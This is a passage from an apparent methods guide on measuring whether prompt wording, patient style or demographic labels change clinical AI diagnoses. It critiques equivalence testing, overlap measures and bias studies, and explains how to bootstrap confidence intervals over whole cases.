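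Noise also makes the estimate less precise. If a model returns each of the two lists half the time, the true baseline is 0.50, but three reruns can only give 1.00 if all three match or 0.33 if they don't.

Making the model perfectly repeatable wouldn't solve this. If it always gave its more probable list, a prompt change that raised one list's probability from 45% to 55% would look like a complete reversal, while one that raised it from 55% to 95% would not show.

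A better solution is to count how often each diagnosis appears under each wording. In the example, the heart diseases appear in 50% of outputs under A and 70% under B, a difference that is easy to understand. For one patient, it would take about 90 reruns of each wording to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Pooling many patients reduces the number of reruns needed per patient, provided the change in wording tends to push the diagnosis in the same direction across patients.

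### Testing whether an effect is small enough to ignore

A small prompt effect that is not statistically significant may mean that the wording hardly matters, or that the study was too small to tell. Equivalence testing requires positive evidence that the effect is small. Before the analysis, the evaluator sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter. The result counts as equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lies within the margin, so an imprecise study fails the test because its interval is too wide.

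In *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, Xia (2026) applied this method to patients' style of speech. Xia had the main complaint and its history in 400 outpatient and emergency cases from a Shanghai hospital rewritten in six styles: neutral, very polite, less educated, anxious, dialectal, and medically well informed. Each case had a list of facts, such as when the symptoms began and which symptoms were absent, and any rewrite that departed from the list was rejected and redone. The study ran every version in Chinese and English on eight models, three times each, for a total of 115,200 calls.

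The models had to give a leading diagnosis, up to three alternatives, the next steps and any warning signs. Xia measured overlap as a Jaccard ratio and set the margin at 0.05. For the five strongest models in Chinese, reruns overlapped at 0.64. The overlap between the neutral style and each of the others was lower by these amounts:

| Style | Loss of overlap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.026 |
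| Less educated | 0.007 | −0.004 to 0.017 |
| Anxious | 0.016 | 0.005 to 0.027 |
| Dialectal | 0.013 | 0.002 to 0.024 |
| Medically well informed | 0.004 | −0.007 to 0.015 |

All five intervals lie inside the margin, and Xia concludes that style does not alter the diagnosis or the content of the output. The table supports a weaker claim, because three of the intervals exclude zero: polite, anxious and dialectal speech changed the output slightly more than rerunning did. Xia interprets the pattern as random fluctuation, but all five styles reduced the overlap.

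Xia also shows how a poor measure can create an effect. A keyword search found 37.1% of the listed facts in outputs for the neutral style and 30.3% for the less educated style, an apparent loss of 6.85 percentage points. Nearly all of the loss came from the main symptom, where the rate fell from 40.4% to 10.7%. The list might contain "retrosternal crushing pain", while the model repeated the patient's phrase, "a heavy pressure in the chest". The medically well-informed style was also a rewrite, but it used standard terms and showed no loss. Xia's explanation is convincing, and the search was a weak measure even for the neutral style, where it missed almost two thirds of the facts.

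### Weaknesses in the equivalence result

The overlap measure compares wording, although Xia calls it semantic. The program split each whole output into pairs of neighbouring characters in Chinese, or words in English, and computed the Jaccard ratio between those sets. It did not extract the diagnoses or match synonyms.

In a long output, one diagnosis makes up a small part of the text. Suppose two outputs each contain 200 distinct pieces and share 156 of them, for a ratio of 156/244, or 0.64. If a rewording replaces a diagnosis that accounts for four of the shared pieces, the ratio falls to 152/248, or 0.61. Losing pulmonary embolism from the list could therefore lower the ratio by only about half the margin.

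Xia's own results show how insensitive the measure is. In the less educated style, the standard term for the main symptom disappeared from about 30% of outputs, yet the overlap fell by only 0.007. That change was probably harmless, but a harmful one of the same size would have been just as hard to see.

The measure can also rank a less stable model above more stable ones. MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, had the highest overlap between reruns in Chinese, at 0.69. But it gave the same leading diagnosis in all three reruns for only 17.8% of cases, the lowest rate of the eight models. Its outputs were also the shortest and may have repeated the same stock phrases around different diagnoses.

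Xia chose the 0.05 margin because it is about three times the width of the baseline's confidence interval, which ran from 0.632 to 0.647, and describes this as three times the model's own random variation. But the width reflects how precisely the study measured the average baseline. It shrinks as the number of cases grows, so a smaller, less informative study would get a more lenient margin. The same rule would have given a margin of about 0.09 with 100 cases and about 0.012 with 6,400. With the 0.012 margin, anxious speech, which had a loss of 0.016, would have failed the test even though the models hadn't changed.

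An evaluator can instead derive a margin from changes that a doctor would notice. Replacing one diagnosis on a list of five lowers a perfect Jaccard ratio by 0.33. If clinicians would tolerate one such replacement in ten comparisons, the margin is about 0.033. Dangerous diagnoses need their own limit, such as allowing the rate at which the model names an embolism to fall by no more than two percentage points. Clinicians may disagree about these numbers, but they can debate them in terms of harm to patients.

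Xia also appears to have subtracted the same baseline in every comparison, calculated from reruns of the neutral style. If a style made the outputs more consistent, this would hide part of its effect, as in the example of the heart and lung lists. The study reran every style, so the data needed for the full formula exist.

The main analysis excluded three of the eight models because their reruns differed too much. The three reruns agreed on the leading diagnosis in 17.8% of cases for MedGemma, 27.3% for Gemma 3 4B and 58.0% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared with 79.8% to 95.1% for the five included models. Xia is right that three reruns can't separate a style effect from this much noise, but excluding the models restricts the conclusion to those that were already fairly consistent. That conclusion is of little use to a clinic that runs a small model on its own computers. Xia adds that the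 excluded models also overlapped about as much between styles as between reruns, but a noisy model would produce that pattern even if style had a moderate effect.

The stated temperature of 0 is doubtful too. Xia reports no errors in any call, but Nette's manual says recent Claude and OpenAI models reject that setting. An intermediary may have removed it, as OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes for another Claude model. If so, the 0.64 may partly reflect ordinary random sampling, though the comparison is still fair if every call used the same settings.

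The results for the leading diagnosis are better evidence for Xia's conclusion. For each of the five models, accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across the six styles. Xia also reviewed all 400 cases for Gemini 4 Carbon and found that the leading diagnosis differed between the neutral and less educated styles in 22 of them (5.5%), always only in detail. Gemini's three reruns agreed fully in 92.0% of cases. If one answer differed from the other two in each of the remaining cases, two reruns chosen at random would differ in about 5.3% of all cases, nearly the same as the 5.5% between styles.

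Even so, accuracy did not fully pass the equivalence test. Xia set a margin of three percentage points, and for five combinations of style and model the interval extended beyond it, by up to 1.83 points. Xia also acknowledges that the cases were easy, with common conditions, typical symptoms and complete information. The prompt named the hospital department as well. For these cases, a patient's style of speech probably has little effect on a leading model's first diagnosis. We don't yet know whether it changes the alternatives or the warning signs. Extracting item sets from the existing outputs would help answer that.

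### Complete records and conversations

Xia cites an opposite result from Omar, Gorenshtein and colleagues (2026), who found in *Impact of patient communication style on agentic AI-generated clinical advice in e-medicine* that a patient's style changed the advice. By Xia's account, the patient in that study talked with an AI agent, and the patient's way of speaking influenced what the agent asked next. Xia's models received all the facts at once and had no chance to ask questions.

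This difference could explain the conflicting results. An anxious patient who keeps returning to the fear of a heart attack may never mention a swollen leg unless the agent asks. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* offers some support, reporting that in the MIT study of altered patient messages, the models' clinical accuracy fell by roughly 7% in simulated conversations.

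But Xia tested no conversations, and the studies differ in other ways. Omar and colleagues looked at the final advice, which may be easier to shift than a diagnosis, and Xia notes that they did not separate changes in the diagnosis from changes in wording. Style may also affect answers outside conversations. The MIT study, by Gourabathina and colleagues, covered static cases as well as conversations, and Medical Economics reports its general finding that small, non-clinical differences in a patient's writing can influence care decisions. This makes the format of the exchange a less certain explanation for the disagreement, but it doesn't refute Xia's result for current models, because the MIT study used older models and some of its rewrites may have made the symptoms sound worse.

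A direct test would give the same models the same cases and styles in both formats, with reruns of each. The difficulty is keeping the facts fixed while a simulated patient talks freely. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) uses strict instructions to keep the facts fixed for a simulated caregiver. The caregiver may not add a symptom or invent an obstacle, must admit that it does not know any detail the case leaves out, and may not become more emotional only because the conversation continues.

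Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations with a health chatbot and found that patients' communication patterns and expressions of emotion varied widely. Their patient simulator handles clinical content separately from emotional state, conversational strategy and style, so a researcher could change the style while keeping the illness the same.

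Conversations will probably need more reruns than complete records, because one different question early on can change everything that follows. If a language model plays the patient, its replies vary too. The evaluator has to rerun the whole conversation, since repeating only the final answer would leave out most of the variation and make the prompt's effect look too large. The evaluator should also record which facts each conversation brought out. If the anxious patient's list lacks pulmonary embolism because the agent never asked about the leg, the fault lies in the questioning, and comparing only the final lists would not reveal it.

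## Telling appropriate variation from spurious inconsistency

Two outputs can overlap poorly because the input changed in a way that matters, because the model chose among several acceptable answers, or because it reacted to something irrelevant. Suppose a model's first list for a patient with chest pain is acute coronary syndrome, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection, reflux and costochondritis. The second list could differ for any of these reasons:

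| Change to the prompt | Change to the list | Reason | Jaccard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note adds that the pain began after violent vomiting | Torn oesophagus replaces costochondritis | Relevant change | 0.67 |
| None | Panic attack replaces costochondritis | Choice between acceptable answers | 0.67 |
| The note is in capital letters | Panic attack replaces pulmonary embolism | Irrelevant change | 0.67 |

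Each pair of lists shares four diagnoses out of six, so the ratio is the same. The torn oesophagus is appropriate variation because a relevant difference between the inputs justifies it, while the loss of the embolism is spurious inconsistency because no such difference does. Strictly speaking, swapping costochondritis for a panic attack on a rerun is also spurious, but it does little harm because either is a reasonable last entry.

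The run-to-run baseline can identify the harmless swap. If reruns of the original note lose costochondritis as often as the reworded note does, the wording didn't cause the loss. But the baseline cannot distinguish the edit about vomiting from the edit to capital letters, since both lower the overlap between variants. Telling them apart requires knowing that vomiting matters to the diagnosis and capital letters do not. The baseline also doesn't show whether the model's alternatives are acceptable. A model may show almost no prompt effect even though it leaves out pulmonary embolism, a dangerous diagnosis, on half of its reruns.

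### Warranted and unwarranted variation in care

Health care researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, calls a difference in care unwarranted if neither the patients' illnesses nor their preferences explain it. Wennberg compares Boston and New Haven, whose populations were demographically well matched and had nearly the same overall rate of surgery. People in New Haven were more than twice as likely to have coronary bypass surgery and 50% more likely to have a hysterectomy. People in Boston were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck and 50% more likely to have a hip replaced. Comparing only the overall rates would miss these differences, just as comparing only the lengths of two lists of diagnoses would miss differences in their contents.

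Wennberg divides care into three categories, and each suggests a standard for a model's output:

- Effective care has proven benefits and involves no substantial trade-off that depends on the patient's preferences, so nearly every eligible patient should receive it. Beta blockers after a heart attack are an example. Among regions with leading heart hospitals, the best gave them to only 83% of ideal candidates and the worst to less than 40%. The counterpart on a diagnosis list is a dangerous condition that fits the facts, which should appear under every wording.
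- Preference-sensitive care offers two or more acceptable options, such as removing a breast tumour or the whole breast. A model may reasonably suggest either, but the choice should follow what the patient wants and not the punctuation of the prompt.
- Supply-sensitive care depends on how many doctors and hospital beds a region has. In the last six months of life, patients had fewer than four consultations each in the lowest region and 23 in the highest. Wennberg reports that doctors find this influence hard to believe because they cannot observe it. The effect of a prompt's wording is just as hard to see for someone who reads a single output.

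Differences can be harmful even when several options are acceptable. *Ethical issues with geographical variations in the provision of health care services* argues that large differences in preference-sensitive care between similar populations deserve attention because patients' preferences are unlikely to explain them.

*Understanding regional variation in euthanasia using geomedical frameworks* describes a weakness in Wennberg's definition, which is that "unwarranted" covers any variation that illness and preference don't explain. If patients in one region are sicker in a way that nobody recorded, their extra care will look unwarranted. Evaluators who write their own prompts largely avoid this problem because they know what changed, but they still have to decide whether the change matters, and how much. *Can feedback approaches reduce unwarranted clinical variation?* uses a definition in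 which care should be a "direct and proportionate response" to the evidence and to patients' needs and informed choices. By that standard, a small difference between patients may justify a small change to a list but not a large one.

### Predicting the effect of each change

Before running the model, the evaluator can write down what each change to the prompt should do:

| Change to a chest-pain case | Expected effect on the list |
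|---|---|
| Capital letters or synonyms | None beyond run-to-run variation |
| Pain began after violent vomiting | Torn oesophagus appears or moves up |
| One leg has been swollen since a long flight | Pulmonary embolism appears or moves up |
| Family practice instead of emergency department | More everyday causes, but dangerous ones that fit the facts remain |

These predictions are metamorphic relations, like the reversed route in the shortest-path example, but some require the output to change. Testing only the harmless changes would give a high score to a model that ignores its input. For example, a model that gave the same five diagnoses to everyone with chest pain would have a perfect overlap of 1.00. Adding the vomiting would reveal the problem, because the model would still not list the torn oesophagus.

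The evaluator can score this by counting how often the expected diagnosis appears after a relevant change, then subtracting how often it appears after harmless ones. The subtraction prevents a model from scoring well by putting a torn oesophagus on every list. Suppose one model has an overlap of 0.95 across harmless changes but adds the expected diagnosis after only 20% of relevant ones, while another has an overlap of 0.80 and adds it after 90%. The second model is probably much more useful, even though it is less stable.

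Very low overlap after a relevant change is not a good sign either. If a new fact should lead the model to replace one of five diagnoses, the ideal Jaccard ratio is 0.67. A ratio of 0.25 would mean that the model had replaced three.

*Green Shielding* includes a pilot study that tested both relevant and irrelevant changes, although it measured accuracy and not overlap. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnosis questions from MedQA and counted how many answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

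| Change | Answers that switched | Accuracy (59.9% before the change) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the history of symptoms | 27.3% | 38.0% |
| Remove test results and vital signs | 14.6% | 51.3% |
| Add urgency and anxiety | 13.6% | 58.7% |
| Rewrite in the first person | 15.2% | 59.6% |

An anxious tone switched nearly as many answers as removing the test results, but it did less net harm. The figures imply that removing the results switched about 11.6% of answers from right to wrong and 3.0% from wrong to right, while the anxious tone switched 7.4% from right to wrong and 6.2% from wrong to right. Random sampling could also produce a nearly even split like the one for tone. Because the model ran at a temperature of 0.7, some of the apparent effect of tone, and perhaps most of it, could be run-to-run variation.

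On MedXpertQA, a harder set of questions, the two changes of tone each switched about 13% of answers, while the two removals of evidence each switched about 10%. GPT-4.1-mini had answered only 19.3% of the questions correctly before any changes, so few correct answers could become wrong. If we ranked the changes by how many answers they switch, we would conclude that tone matters more to a diagnosis than symptoms do.

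### Differences between male and female patients

Tsintsiper and colleagues predicted that the patient's sex would make no difference in their 50 cases. At a temperature of 0.5, the lists for men and women contained different diagnoses in 58 to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Mean Jaccard ratios ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. The researchers interpret these differences as sex bias.

That interpretation needs a same-sex baseline, but they compared only the merged male list with the merged female list. They could have split the ten male runs into two groups of five, merged each group, and measured the overlap between the two lists. For a fair comparison, they could then have measured the overlap between a list merged from five male runs and one merged from five female runs. If both ratios were 0.75, there would be no sign that sex had reduced the overlap.

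The results at other temperatures suggest that sampling caused a good part of the difference. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, the overlap between male and female lists fell from 0.76 to 0.50 for ChatGPT and from 0.78 to 0.62 for Claude. Raising the temperature adds no new reason for the lists to differ by gender. The reported test statistics imply that temperature accounted for about twice as much of the variation in overlap as the choice of model, although the paper calls the influence of temperature limited.

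Another experiment in the same study gives better evidence that the models associate illnesses with a sex. The researchers removed the patient's sex from the cases and made the models guess it. At a temperature of 0.5, all four models labelled every cardiology and urology patient male and every psychiatry and rheumatology patient female. Chance cannot explain such uniform answers, but they may overstate the bias. A model forced to choose could name the more common sex every time, even if only 60% of real patients were that sex. When the researchers allowed the models to decline, ChatGPT always did, and the others declined in 58 to 84% of runs. The guesses also don't show how much a stated sex changes a list of diagnoses.

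The prediction of no effect may be too strict for this task. The prompt asked for the five most likely diagnoses in order, and some of the candidates are more common in one sex, such as gallstones and lupus in women and abdominal aortic aneurysms in men. Doctors might order the same first tests for a man and a woman and still rank the possible causes differently. A difference in frequency could justify swapping the fifth and sixth diagnoses, but not dropping a heart attack from a woman's list when her symptoms suggest one.

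Sometimes the list should change. For example, ectopic pregnancy belongs on the list for a young woman with lower abdominal pain, but not for a man with the same pain. Including such cases would show whether a model uses the patient's sex where it matters. The tables published by Tsintsiper and colleagues show how much the lists differed but not which diagnoses differed, so readers can't separate the justified differences from the rest. The cases and code are public, so another team could rerun the test and check which differences were justified.

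*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of Chinese models, is better suited to separating these effects. The researchers varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance in 19 cases, producing 32 versions of each, and ran every version 25 times. With that many reruns, an evaluator can calculate a separate baseline for each version of each case.

### Race, housing and sexual orientation

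Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 500 invented emergency cases. Each case appeared once without a social label and 23 times with one, such as "Black", "unhoused" or "high-income". The models chose from fixed answers to four questions, about urgency, testing, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. For each model and question, the researchers calculated the average absolute difference between the labelled patients' scores and the unlabelled patients' scores:

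| Question | Smallest difference for any model | Largest difference for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Further testing | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Treatment | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Mental health assessment | 2.2% | 25.0% |

The small differences are hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, the study did not control for run-to-run variation. Absolute differences are never negative, so random ones don't cancel out. If rerunning the urgency question on 500 cases changed the answer in 10% of them, with either direction equally likely, chance alone would produce a score of about 1.1%, so it is not a plausible explanation for 25%.

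Two physicians reviewed the cases in which a label had led at least five of the nine models to start recommending a mental health assessment. They found no clinical reason for one in any of these cases, which is strong evidence that the recommendations were unjustified. One patient was a 45-year-old with back pain after lifting a heavy box. The researchers accept that higher rates of depression in some groups might explain part of the pattern, but they consider the increase too large for this to explain fully. Higher rates might justify an extra question during an examination, but recommending a full assessment for back pain is disproportionate.

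In four of the five published examples, "heterosexual" was among the labels that led to the recommendation, which suggests that mentioning sexual orientation at all also had an influence. Emergency notes seldom mention it unless someone considers it relevant, so including it may have made a mental health question seem more relevant. An unexpected but neutral detail, such as being left-handed, would be a useful control. The mention cannot explain everything, however, because gay, bisexual and transgender patients received the recommendation about 32% more often than heterosexual patients.

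The larger version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 covered 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and more than 1.7 million outputs, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' institution. Mount Sinai describes the changes in the models' decisions as occasional.

Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports the best-known figure from that version, that some LGBTQIA+ groups received recommendations for mental health assessments "six to seven times more often than clinically indicated". The figure compares the models with physicians, so it combines the effect of the label with any general tendency of the models to recommend too many assessments. Suppose physicians would assess 5% of patients, while a model recommends assessment for 20% of unlabelled patients and 33%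 of labelled ones. The rate for labelled patients is then 6.6 times the physicians' rate but only 1.65 times the rate for unlabelled patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* presents the same figure as a comparison with other groups of patients, which would mean that the label had a far larger effect.

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over GPT-4o. OpenAI has since replaced both models, but the result shows that a newer model does not automatically respond less to these labels.

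### Rewrites that change the request

Rewriting a patient's question can change the request even when it preserves every fact about the patient. The main experiment in *Green Shielding* used 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. A language model rewrote each one as a neutral description in the third person, without the patient's fear or unrelated personal details.

To score the answers, three larger models proposed sets of plausible, highly likely and dangerous diagnoses for each patient, and a diagnosis counted if at least two of the three agreed. Two of the five tested models illustrate the results:

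| Source of the list | Average length | Listed diagnoses that were plausible | Highly likely diagnoses covered | Dangerous diagnoses covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, original message | 7.48 | 78.1% | 74.3% | 44.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, neutral rewrite | 3.42 | 87.9% | 50.8% | 25.3% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, original message | 4.53 | 84.4% | 64.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, neutral rewrite | 3.76 | 86.6% | 51.2% | 26.6% |
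| Doctors' replies to the original messages | 2.18 | 83.4% | 41.3% | 16.7% |

All five models shifted in the same direction on every measure in the table. For lists of GPT-5-mini's average lengths, the Jaccard ratio between the two versions could not exceed about 0.46. From that ratio, a reader could tell that the lists had changed a lot, but not that the share of plausible diagnoses had risen while many dangerous ones had disappeared. The averages imply that rewriting the prompts removed roughly 2.8 plausible diagnoses from GPT-5-mini's list for every 1.2 implausible ones. The rewritten prompts also brought the models closer to the doctors, whose replies were the shortest and covered the fewest dangerous conditions. A doctor answering a message online may well consider more conditions than the reply mentions, so it is not clearly an improvement for the models to resemble these replies.

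It is unclear how much of this change is spurious, because the rewrite also replaced the patient's question. Every neutral version ended with "What is the most likely diagnosis?", and the rewriting instructions prohibited asking for a list of possibilities. A shorter list is an appropriate answer to that question. A check compared the clinical facts in the two versions, but its instructions did not require the questions to match.

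Neutralising only the tone, or only the format of the request, also shifted the results more than neutralising the content did, so tone may have some effect of its own. Adding the same final question to both versions would be a cleaner test, because any remaining difference could not come from the request.

### A doctor's opinion in the prompt

Doctors who ask a model for a second opinion may include their own opinion in the prompt. Their reasoning is relevant information, so some change in the output is appropriate. But the model should give less weight to a poor argument than to a good one.

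In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published hospital cases. The models first diagnosed each case alone. They then received it with either an expert's list of diagnoses and next steps or the reasoning of an imagined inexperienced doctor whose list lacked the correct diagnosis.

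The researchers measured how many items the model's list shared with the expert doctor's list. After the models saw the expert's opinion, the share of runs with at least three diagnoses in common rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the corresponding share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. More overlap is not necessarily better, because a model can increase it by copying the expert.

Expert input raised the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. The expert's list always included that diagnosis, so copying alone could produce a gain. Lopez and colleagues say they cannot easily separate copying from better reasoning. Poor input lowered the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

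Testing a model with both expert and poor input shows more than testing it with only one. Qwen3-80B-A3B-Instruct gained 44.2 points with expert input and lost 11.7 with poor input, so it appears to have followed the doctor's input whether it was good or poor. Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting gained 9.2 points from expert input and lost nothing measurable from poor input, which is closer to the desired behaviour. Its gain may have been smaller partly because it solved more cases without help.

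The doctor's confidence is relevant information too. In tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, telling the model the doctor was unsure recovered accuracy lost to poor input and kept the benefit of expert input.

### Clinician review of the differences

Predictions will not cover every change in a list, so clinicians have to judge some of the differences afterwards. They need to read only the items that appear in some outputs but not others. In the three chest-pain lists used earlier to explain the overlap formulas, those are five of the seven diagnoses. For each one, they decide whether it belongs on the list for this patient and how much harm leaving it out could do. They then see the two prompts and decide whether the difference between them justifies the difference between the lists.

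Hiding which prompt produced which list makes it harder for the clinician to favour one list. The evaluator should also include some prompt changes that ought to alter the list, to catch a clinician who marks every difference as unjustified. If the prompts differ in the patient's race or sex, separate clinicians can judge the two versions, since one who sees both may guess the test's purpose and adjust their answers.

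The evaluator should review a random sample of the differences. In Omar and colleagues' study, physicians reviewed cases where the output had changed in at least five of the nine models. That is a sensible way to find clear failures, but it can't show what proportion of all the changes were unjustified.

Clinicians also disagree. When the two clinicians in *Green Shielding* edited the lists of plausible diagnoses, at least one of them removed something from 46% of the lists, but they agreed on a removal in only 6%. Both thought something was missing from 18% of the lists, yet by the published count they never added the same diagnosis. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to patients' messages that left out important information.

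An evaluator can report disputed differences separately so that a single total doesn't hide the disagreement. Suppose two clinicians review 100 differences and agree that 60 are justified or harmless and 25 are spurious and potentially harmful, but disagree about the other 15. The number of potentially harmful differences is then between 25 and 40, depending on whose judgment the reader accepts.

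Importance weights can hide a dangerous omission in an average, which grading the possible harm of each item also avoids. Lopez and colleagues had clinicians grade the inexperienced doctor's harmful suggestions from mild to potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal ones, and Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11.1%.

### Consistency and honest uncertainty

Advocates of demographic testing argue that an evaluator can find unjustified differences without knowing the correct treatment. If two patients differ only in race, and race has no bearing on their illness, giving them different advice is a fault whichever advice is better. Advocates accept that some advice should differ, such as screening recommendations that depend on age or sex. They check whether a model's advice varies in the direction and by the amount that such factors justify. A model could do very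 well on medical exams and still fail this test, so they don't expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

Critics reply that medical decisions depend on values and theories as well as evidence, and a short prompt leaves much of this unspecified. A model that has learned to imitate many kinds of writers may answer one prompt like a cautious doctor and another like a doctor who avoids unnecessary tests. Some of the variation would then reflect the range of defensible answers. They would therefore specify the evidence and values in the prompt before judging the model. They also worry that rewarding consistent answers could teach a model to hide its uncertainty.

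Uncertainty explains low overlap between runs better than it explains a systematic difference between groups. Suppose a model is uncertain whether to recommend a mental health assessment and does so on half of its runs. Two runs will disagree half the time, but over many runs, Black and white patients will receive the recommendation equally often. If the rates are instead 30% for one group and 60% for the other, the racial label has affected the advice.

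Uncertainty can still increase a label's effect, because a small influence is more likely to change a borderline decision. Consistent with this, Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 100 invented emergency cases with ten repeats of each prompt and found the largest gaps between groups in ambiguous cases. Adding clinical detail might therefore narrow the gaps, as critics expect, but patients with ambiguous symptoms would still receive unequal advice.

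*The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care* reports that Wennberg's first study, in Vermont, found large differences in care between areas that seemed to reflect doctors' uncertainty about when to use a service. Health-services researchers still considered these differences unwarranted because they did not come from patients' needs, their informed wishes or evidence about what worked. When several options are acceptable, Wennberg recommends explaining them and letting the patient choose. A model can similarly present the alternatives instead of picking one at random.

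The critics' concern about incentives is more persuasive. If a model rates pulmonary embolism and pneumonia as equally likely and names one at random, its reruns overlap at 0.50 on average. It could raise the score to 1.00 by always naming pneumonia, even with no more information about the patient. But it would also score 1.00 if it named both every time and described them as equally likely. The risk is therefore greatest when the prompt allows only one answer. An evaluator can reduce it by allowing several answers and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. None of these studies trained a model to be consistent and then measured whether it expressed uncertainty less often, so they don't show how serious the risk is in practice.

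Standardising the prompt has a similar risk. In *Green Shielding*, 94.6% of GPT-5-mini's answers to the original messages included a caveat that there was too little information for a firm diagnosis, but only 22.5% did after the neutral rewrite. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate fell from 63.9% to 14.6%. The rewrite added a question about the most likely diagnosis, which probably caused some of the fall. But it added no facts about the patient, so it gave no better grounds for confidence.

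## Reporting overlap with bootstrapped intervals

A mean overlap depends partly on which cases are in the test. If a model's outputs overlap at 0.50 on average for ten patients with chest pain, ten other patients might have given 0.40 or 0.60. A bootstrapped 95% confidence interval estimates this uncertainty without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve.

### The algorithm

1. Compute one overlap score per case by averaging the Jaccard ratio over all pairs of that case's outputs.
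2. Draw as many cases as the test contains, at random and with replacement. Some cases will come up more than once and others not at all.
3. Average the scores of the drawn cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these averages as the ends of the interval.

Suppose the ten patients have scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.50. One draw might contain 0.30, 0.35, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.55, 0.70, 0.95 and 0.95. It includes the highest score twice, leaves out three patients, and averages 0.565. Over thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the averages run from roughly 0.38 to 0.63.

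Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 resamples for routine use, so that two people who analyse the same data get nearly the same interval. More resamples make the ends of the interval more repeatable, but only more cases add information about patients. If scores vary as much as these ten do, a margin of 0.05 on either side of the mean requires about 65 cases, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 400.

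In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many cases, because the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives nearly the same interval. The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. For the ten patients, this formula gives 0.37 to 0.63. The bootstrap is more useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as the gap between the best and worst wordings.

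### Why to resample whole cases

Ten variants give 45 pairs per case, so ten cases give 450 pair scores. Resampling those scores as if they were independent would make the interval much too narrow. The 45 pairs in a case all concern the same patient, and each output appears in nine of them, so one odd output lowers nine scores.

In a smaller example, each of the ten cases has three variants, and its three pair scores are equal. The 30 scores come from only ten patients, as if each case's score had been listed three times. Resampling the 30 scores gives an interval of about 0.43 to 0.58, which is too narrow by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

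Pair scores within a case are usually similar rather than equal. If they have a correlation of *ρ* and each case has *m* pairs, the interval is too narrow by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With 45 pairs and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.8.

Miller found errors of this kind on real tests. MGSM contains 250 math problems, each in about ten languages, so its structure resembles a set of cases with ten variants each. Ignoring the grouping gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points, while accounting for it gave 1.62. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Its analysis resamples whole questions, keeping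 all the paraphrases of each one together.

The appendix of *Green Shielding* describes a different method, which treats all combinations of a question and a run as exchangeable and resamples them 2,000 times. Each combination keeps its results from before and after the prompt change together, which is a good way to measure the difference between them. But runs of the same question usually resemble each other more than runs of different questions do, so with several runs per question the interval will tend to be too narrow.

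Resampling individual runs makes the interval too narrow by an amount that depends on how often the runs agree. If each of the study's 949 MedQA questions had three runs that always agreed, resampling whole questions would give GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy a margin of about 3.1 percentage points, while resampling individual runs would give 1.8. With one run per question, the two methods are the same.

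*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) avoids the problem by averaging the five answers to each prompt before resampling the prompts 10,000 times. Averaging also makes the software simpler to use, because it leaves one score per case and the evaluator doesn't have to group the answers. *SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images to captions, warns that the bootstrap function in SciPy, a common Python library, does not detect which captions belong to which image. *evalci* (2026) describes a library that handles repeated answers and paired comparisons directly.

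Cases can also form groups, for instance when several come from the same hospital or were written by the same clinician. In *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), the choice of resampling unit changed the ranking of models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs from several code repositories. The leading tier contained 13 models when the researchers resampled individual tasks, 12 when they resampled within each repository, and only four when they accounted for effects shared by a whole repository. An evaluator with cases from many hospitals should resample hospitals. With only three or four hospitals, no form of resampling can reliably show how much hospitals differ.

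### Two studies of prompt wording

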